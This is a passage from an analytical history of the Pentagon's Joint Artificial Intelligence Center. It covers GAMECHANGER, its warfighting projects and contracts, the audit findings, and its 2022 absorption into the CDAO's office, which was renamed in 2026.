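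The JAIC transferred GAMECHANGER to the Pentagon's comptroller on February 1, 2022. At the time, GAMECHANGER had more than 7,500 users and 38,000 documents from 28 official sources. The recipient, exact date and number of users are all on record, which is much better evidence of a successful handover than exists for most JAIC products.

Brookings reports that GAMECHANGER grew from roughly 20 users in 2022 to 21,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure is inconsistent with the JAIC's 7,500 unless the two counted users very differently. Brookings also mentions 20 people who tested GAMECHANGER before its release in 2020, so it may have misdated the starting figure, though the later growth was large either way.

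The evidence on time saved is weaker. One manager told Brookings that checking a policy's references might take three hours by hand and "probably" ten minutes with GAMECHANGER. A member of the development team said the department had an "opportunity to save" 16,800 hours a month. The calculation assumed that more than 50 organizations each spend seven hours reviewing a policy, for a total of 1,400 hours per policy. But 50 organizations would spend only 350 hours, and reaching 1,400 would require 200 organizations or four rounds of review. The estimate also includes all the time spent on reviews, including reading and judgment, which a search engine can't do.

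GAMECHANGER was fairly cheap, costing between $8 million and $15 million from 2019 to 2024. That is about $400 to $700 for each of its 21,000 users, which would be a bargain if most of them regularly saved a few hours, though some may have tried it only once. The team published its code, and the FBI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency built their own versions. The original application lasted until June 2026, when the CDAO (2026) moved its search functions to a newer AI platform.

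### The flagship initiative

Mulchandani called joint warfighting the JAIC's flagship and "the hardest problem at the DoD for us to take on". *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Keeps Branching Out* (Tadjdeh, 2020) reports that he thought the algorithms for the early maintenance and disaster projects "were not that hard". For warfighting, commanders would also have to learn how to use the output of AI systems. The JAIC planned to start with decision support and work toward autonomy later. An enemy will also try to deceive the models, a difficulty that doesn't arise when a model monitors a helicopter engine.

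The initiative's largest planned product was a data platform for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. In early 2020, staff still organized much of the military's operations and intelligence data by hand. For instance, a radar track, a drone image and an intercepted radio signal might all relate to the same vehicle, but somebody had to match them by time and place. The JAIC planned to survey the existing tools and data in FY2020 and design a repeatable way to combine the data. In FY2021 it would add AI for identifying, tracking and targeting.

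The JAIC's influence over JADC2 may have been smaller than this suggests. In an interview for *The Pentagon's $800M Effort to Embed AI In Decisions in 'All Tiers'* (Boyd, 2020), the initiative's director, Colonel Brad Boyd (no relation), compared the JAIC's role to a consultant's. The platform does not appear in the initiative's FY2022 plans. *JAIC shifts focus to data management tools, infrastructure* (Munoz, February 2021) reported that the JAIC was turning from joint warfighting toward data and tools for the whole military, so the platform may have become part of that work.

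A smaller project, the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant, was for the people who handle requests for artillery and air support. Mulchandani told reporters in July 2020 that they may have to watch 10 to 15 chat windows at once (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms*, 2020). The software would condense the messages and highlight the most important ones. The JAIC worked with the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and an Army office for tactical communications. There is no public figure for how many messages the software handled correctly.

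Project Smart Sensor would put AI on board drones. FireNet, the wildfire system, needed the drone to send video to a ground center, but an enemy can jam that link. With onboard processing, a drone could analyze what its sensors detect and send back only the important parts. The JAIC's FY2022 goals were to finish the onboard processing and navigation, then hand the project to the offices that manage the MQ-9 Reaper and the Air Force's special operations aircraft. Smart Sensor may have been the unnamed flagship project that Mulchandani described to C4ISRNET and other outlets as "very tactical edge AI", meaning AI that runs close to the fighting. The Defense Information Systems Agency gave no flight test results.

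The initiative also built tools for wargaming and planning which forces the military will need. The Joint Staff's J8 directorate, which studies such questions, was to receive an improved interface for its air-to-air planning tool and a new tool covering all types of forces. The JAIC also planned to "integrate Strategy Robot into ATO". In a budget document, ATO usually means permission to run software on a network, but here it could mean the air tasking order, the military's schedule of air missions. No published study shows whether any of these tools led to better plans.

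### Booz Allen's $800 million contract

GSA (2020), the US government's main purchasing agency, announced $800 million for the warfighting task order, but this was a ceiling, which Tadjdeh puts at $806 million. The contracts database HigherGov lists $443.2 million in obligations, or 55 percent of the $800 million, in a record last updated in April 2025, two weeks before the order was due to end. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, so the amount paid may have been lower. The CDAO took over the order in 2022, and the record does not show how much of the total dates from the JAIC's time.

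Colonel Boyd said the JAIC had only 172 people and did not want to manage 50 separate contracts for tasks such as labeling data. Booz Allen would manage the subcontractors instead. In VentureBeat's *The Pentagon's Joint AI Center wants to be like Silicon Valley* (2020), Mulchandani said the JAIC also needed help fitting AI models to drones and other hardware in the field. These are sensible reasons for hiring one large contractor, but doing so also made the JAIC more dependent on it. Booz Allen had a role in at least three of the four later initiatives.

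### Human control and targeting

The move into warfighting revived the dispute over Project Maven. In 2018, thousands of Google employees had signed a letter objecting to the company's work on Maven, and Google withdrew from the project. Some of the employees particularly disliked the idea of helping the military choose targets. Peace activists and privacy advocates were also skeptical of the Pentagon's plans for AI.

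Mulchandani said that many JAIC products would go into weapons systems, but that "none of them right now" would be autonomous weapons. When a reporter asked about Shanahan's earlier remark that the military was about to test its first "lethal" AI, Mulchandani said the product would have human operators and remain under human control. He also said that the JAIC was not investing in facial recognition and that it had contracts with all the major technology companies, including Google.

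The Pentagon's rules partly support these assurances. One directive requires a detailed review of automated systems that could kill people, but doesn't ban them. The department also adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and Colonel Boyd said every JAIC contract required companies to follow them. Breaking Defense noted that the principles themselves were not yet legally binding.

Breaking Defense also distinguished Maven, which used image recognition to track potential targets, from the JAIC's newer work, much of which used language processing to sort messages. This fairly describes the fire support assistant. But the Defense Information Systems Agency had already listed "the autonomous application of systems, sensors, and targeting solutions" among the initiative's aims in February 2020. Its FY2022 plans included products called Target Development and Precision Targeting, so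 the critics were right that the JAIC was moving into targeting.

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision also answers only part of the objection. An officer who relies on software to pick out urgent messages may never see one that it ranks too low, such as a warning that friendly troops are near the target. The officer's control depends on how often the software makes such mistakes, but the JAIC did not publish error rates for its warfighting tools.

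## Why the JAIC was absorbed into the CDAO's office

By 2021 the JAIC was shifting from building AI for other offices to helping them build it themselves. It had little time to finish this change, because in December 2021 the deputy secretary of defense announced a new office that would take over both the JAIC and the staff who managed the department's data.

### From products to services

The JAIC's leaders were already rethinking its role in July 2020. Defense Daily's *DoD's Acting AI Director Details Refined Business Model, Priorities For 'JAIC 2.0'* reports that acting director Mulchandani wanted to apply the lessons of the first, lower-risk projects and deliver tools across the Pentagon. Michael Groen, a Marine Corps lieutenant general who was director by that November, moved the JAIC further from product development. GAO's March 2022 audit describes a shift from developing its own AI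 products to providing technical services, help with purchasing, and advice to the rest of the department.

An office of fewer than 200 people could not build software for every unit that wanted it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress created in 2018, made the same point in its final report in March 2021. Under Groen the JAIC therefore set up services that other offices could use, which GAO's February 2022 report on weapon systems describes:

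- Six companies agreed to supply specialists on demand, from data scientists to test engineers. The department had committed about $8.1 million to them by October 2021.
- An online marketplace, Tradewind, would take an office from a stated need to a signed prototype agreement in 30 to 60 days. It was due to open in January 2022.
- Approved vendors would label, clean and package data for offices that couldn't do it themselves, starting in February 2022.
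- Other vendors would test AI systems independently, starting in March 2022.

Most of these services were due to open in the same weeks that the JAIC's successor took over, so there is almost no evidence of how well the JAIC would have run them.

The shift was also incomplete. The JAIC still had six mission initiatives in June 2021, and an official told GAO that it had committed roughly $50 million to Smart Sensor, its drone project, in FY2021. That was about 18 percent of the JAIC's budget for the year and six times what the department had spent on the specialists.

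### The Joint Common Foundation

The most ambitious service was the Joint Common Foundation (JCF), a shared cloud platform. Until then, each AI program had to arrange its own computing, security approvals and tools. The JCF let anyone with a standard department identity card log in, find shared data and software, and start building a model. Once the JAIC approved a project, its team would also get tools to package the model, secure it and send it to users.

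The platform was late. Janes' *Pentagon fields early version of advanced AI development platform* reports that internal users had early versions by September 2020, and that the JAIC planned to host the platform on JEDI, the department's large cloud contract. The JAIC announced a first working version on Amazon's cloud in March 2021 and another on Microsoft's in May, and the department canceled JEDI in July. According to Defense Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's Common Development Platform Reaches IOC*, Groen promised monthly upgrades on the way to full operation. JAIC officials later told GAO they had no date for that milestone, and blamed the loss of JEDI, budget and contracting problems, and COVID-19.

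The initiatives' goal for FY2021 was to do 90 percent of their development and testing on the JCF. No figure has been published for how close they came, but they almost certainly missed it. The platform opened five months into that fiscal year, and in July 2021 it had only 100 users and seven projects. Even if all seven projects belonged to the JAIC, that was few compared with the initiatives' workload, since the former cyber line alone had six products planned for the next year.

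The JAIC chose not to make its tools compulsory because it didn't want to stifle work already under way in the services. The Army was building its own AI platform, Coeus. In the fall of 2021 the JAIC was still relying on word of mouth to attract users to the JCF, while Advana, the comptroller's data platform, had at least 20,000 users in 42 defense organizations. The two platforms had different purposes, since most people use Advana to look things up or analyze spending and few need to train a model. Still, it was fairly clear that Advana would be the one to survive a merger.

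The department told GAO in January 2023 that it had merged the key parts of the JCF into Advana. In September 2025 the CDAO confirmed that the department had stopped supporting the JCF and developed alternatives. GAO had recommended a roadmap for bringing users onto the JCF. It now lists that recommendation as implemented, even though the department no longer supports the JCF, because the department produced a roadmap for the merged tools and users adopted the alternatives.

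### What the auditors found

Most of the JAIC's difficulties were problems of the whole Defense Department. Officials in the Pentagon's research and engineering office told GAO that when a weapons program said it had data available, the data were typically unusable for AI. For example, a program might have thousands of hours of video in which nobody had labeled the tanks. DARPA officials thought that labeling everything the department had already collected would be too hard, and that programs should collect data in a standard format from then on.

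Purchasing was slow because the department had designed its procedures for ships and aircraft, which take years to specify and build. Officials also complained that the different parts of the department developed AI in isolation, so they couldn't share data and tools. The JAIC was supposed to fix this but had little power to do it. The 2018 memo that created it only "highly encouraged" the services to work with it on new AI projects, although they had to coordinate with it on any project above $15 million a year. In a 2019 study of the department's AI posture, RAND concluded that the JAIC lacked the authority, visibility and resources that its mandate required.

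The inspector general's June 2020 audit, which GAO summarizes, recommended that the JAIC adopt a standard definition of AI, find a way to account for all AI projects, and develop ways of sharing data. Officials told GAO in July 2021 that they had closed or resolved these recommendations. However, when GAO surveyed 39 organizations between June and October 2021, only 24 percent of respondents used the definition in the department's own AI strategy, while half used the one in a 2020 law.

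The accounting of AI projects was no better. The JAIC's April 2021 inventory of 685 projects left out classified work and everything the department paid for with operation and maintenance funds, including the JAIC's own running costs, and nobody could estimate how many projects were missing.

GAO's survey results on collaboration with the JAIC were more mixed. Respondents rated collaboration as little or some in 49 percent of their 101 working relationships with it, and as moderate or great in about half. Respondents from 20 organizations said unclear roles hindered collaboration. One intelligence official said the services and agencies were poorly represented at the JAIC's subcommittees, which were still being organized and tended to discuss basic issues.

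### How the merger happened

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the change in stages:

1. On December 8, 2021, she created the position of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and made the new officer's staff the successor to the JAIC. She gave an adviser until January 15 to write a plan.
2. On February 1, 2022, the new office began initial operation. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer, became acting CDAO, and he held both jobs when he testified to the U.S. House of Representatives that year.
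3. Hicks set June 1, 2022, as the deadline for full operation.
4. The department intended to close the JAIC formally by the end of FY2022, in September.

The December order covered three offices. In February, Hicks added a fourth, the office that ran Advana, in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022).

| Office | Its job | What changed |
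|---|---|---|
| JAIC | Building and supporting AI projects | The CDAO's office replaced it |
| Defense Digital Service | Sending software experts to urgent technical problems | The CDAO became its supervisor |
| Chief Data Officer | Making common, usable data available across the department | The staff moved to the CDAO's office, but by law the officer still reported through the chief information officer |
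| Advana office | Running the comptroller's data platform | The CDAO took control of it, as far as the law allowed |

A second memo that day, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), divided responsibilities between the CDAO and other senior officials. The research and engineering office would lead AI policy from basic research through early prototypes. The CDAO would lead adoption from operational prototypes, which soldiers try out, to everyday use. This put the CDAO in charge of the stage where many JAIC projects had stalled. But the chief information officer kept control of cloud computing, networks and cybersecurity, which the CDAO's products would need.

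Hicks also wanted a draft charter by June 1, 2022, to settle the CDAO's powers permanently. The CDAO did not issue one until November 2024.

### Who the JAIC reported to

Accounts differ on whom the JAIC reported to before the merger. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the December 2021 memo as moving the office's reporting line from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary, but GAO reports that the change had already happened.

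GAO is right that the JAIC's director reported directly to the deputy secretary in the center's last year. Section 232 of the FY2021 defense authorization act, which became law in January 2021, required this arrangement for two years, and GAO's auditors found that the department had made the change. The deputy secretary dealt with the director directly in a September 2021 memo that authorized him to obtain and reuse data from across the department. The Congressional Research Service's account fits the JAIC's original reporting line in 2018 but leaves out its last year.

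The merger therefore can't have been a way to move the Pentagon's AI staff out of the chief information officer's organization. For the first few months they worked for the chief information officer again, because Sherman was also acting CDAO. Hicks did change the time limit. The two years would have run out in January 2023, whereas her memo set no end date. A later deputy secretary could still reverse it with another memo.

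### The official reason and the alternatives

Hicks praised the progress that many parts of the department had made, but wrote that "stronger alignment and synchronization are needed". She gave no examples, but the list of offices she joined implies that they had been working too separately, and documents from 2021 support her. The JAIC was building one shared platform while the comptroller ran another, Advana. The JAIC used Advana's contractors for GAMECHANGER and for its inventory of AI projects. When Hicks started a program that June to bring AI to the military's regional commands, the Chief Data Officer's staff organized one set of visiting teams and the JAIC organized another.

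The JAIC's weak authority is a second possible cause. GAO and RAND both documented the weakness, but its role in the merger is an inference, and the terms of the merger are evidence against it. The CDAO inherited the powers of the offices it replaced and got no control over the services' budgets. Congress had let the JAIC sign its own contracts, up to a total of $75 million from FY2021 through FY2025, and the CDAO inherited that power with the same limits. These terms did little to stop the services from ignoring the new office, which suggests that this was not Hicks's main concern.

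Another explanation is that the JAIC's prototypes had not spread. This problem is also well documented, above all in the slow adoption of predictive maintenance, but Hicks never gave it as a reason. She did write that the CDAO would "selectively scale proven" solutions, which fits this explanation because it suggests less interest in starting new projects. However, Groen had been moving the JAIC in that direction for a year, and Hicks didn't need a new office to let him continue.

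The best explanation beyond the official one is that data had turned out to be the real obstacle. Officials told GAO so repeatedly, and the JAIC's own projects had run into it. The maintenance team, for example, was still trying to assemble Black Hawk records more than a year after it began. Hicks issued a set of "data decrees" on sharing data in May 2021, then put the AI staff in the same office as the people who set data policy and the people who ran the main data platform. This explanation is an inference from how she built the office, since she did not write that the JAIC had failed for lack of data. It is also compatible with the official reason, because separate offices are a bigger problem when one has data that another needs.

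### What survived

GAMECHANGER survived longest in recognizable form. The JAIC transferred it to the comptroller on February 1, 2022, the day that Hicks gave the CDAO control of the comptroller's Advana office. That office was probably the recipient, in which case the JAIC's best-documented handover left GAMECHANGER with the JAIC's own successor on the same day. GAMECHANGER held more than 50,000 documents by June 2026, according to the CDAO. GenAI.mil, the platform that took over its searches, is open to all department employees.

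Tradewind also lasted. The CDAO's undated web page *Analytic Tools* links to it in the main menu, under the name Tradewinds. Both surviving products were useful to almost any office, and neither had to run on a particular aircraft or be included in one service's budget. Most of the other products disappear from public view after the JAIC's last detailed plans, though some may still be in use under other names.

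Work on joint command and control continued, but the old problem remained. MeriTalk reported in 2025 on a GAO warning that the services would keep pursuing their own projects "largely in isolation" unless the department set up a framework to guide their spending.

Advana, which had outlasted the JCF, ran into trouble in 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in July that the Pentagon had halted plans for a large follow-on contract and that senior staff were leaving the CDAO's office, some of whom would not be replaced. A month later, Defense One (2025) reported that the department no longer had enough people who knew where its data were. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," one official said. By 2026 the CDAO was calling its data platform the War Data Platform. It appears to be a continuation of Advana, since the help desk's email address still contained "Advana".

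### The CDAO's office since 2025

The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 14, 2025, when Steve Feinberg, who then held that post, had it report instead to the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg wrote that this would tie AI research more closely to the use of AI in the field. The Congressional Research Service called the change "an effective demotion". Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought the military would take the move to mean that AI "isn't a priority", whatever the intent. Supporters replied that it would make the Pentagon better at taking AI from the laboratory to the battlefield.

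The Defense Innovation Unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that the arrangement had "impeded its influence". Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense. But Feinberg's change addressed a weakness of the 2022 arrangement, in which one official led AI policy up to the early prototype and another led it after that.

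The realignment also reopened the question of the CDAO's powers. Its charter was only nine months old when Feinberg told the research and engineering office to update it. In August 2026 officials told GAO that they expected to finish the update in April 2027. The rules on how the services should work with the CDAO, which GAO had asked for in March 2022, were on hold pending that update. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for the military's ethical use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026.

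On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO's office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes".

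The department did not publish a reporting line with the new name. The last one on record is Feinberg's, which placed the office under research and engineering. The unfinished work on the charter suggests that this arrangement still applied in August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found in late November that the office's website listed only Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the command-and-control software that had become the department's flagship AI program. The software descends from Project Maven, which the JAIC had treated as a model but never controlled.

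The department again has a short list of AI projects. Its 2026 AI strategy sets out seven "pace setting" projects, compared with the JAIC's six initiatives in June 2021. In June 2026 the CDAO described the new projects as its route to an "AI-first" military. The department said in November that existing programs would continue under the new name, so the seven projects were presumably still running at the end of the year.
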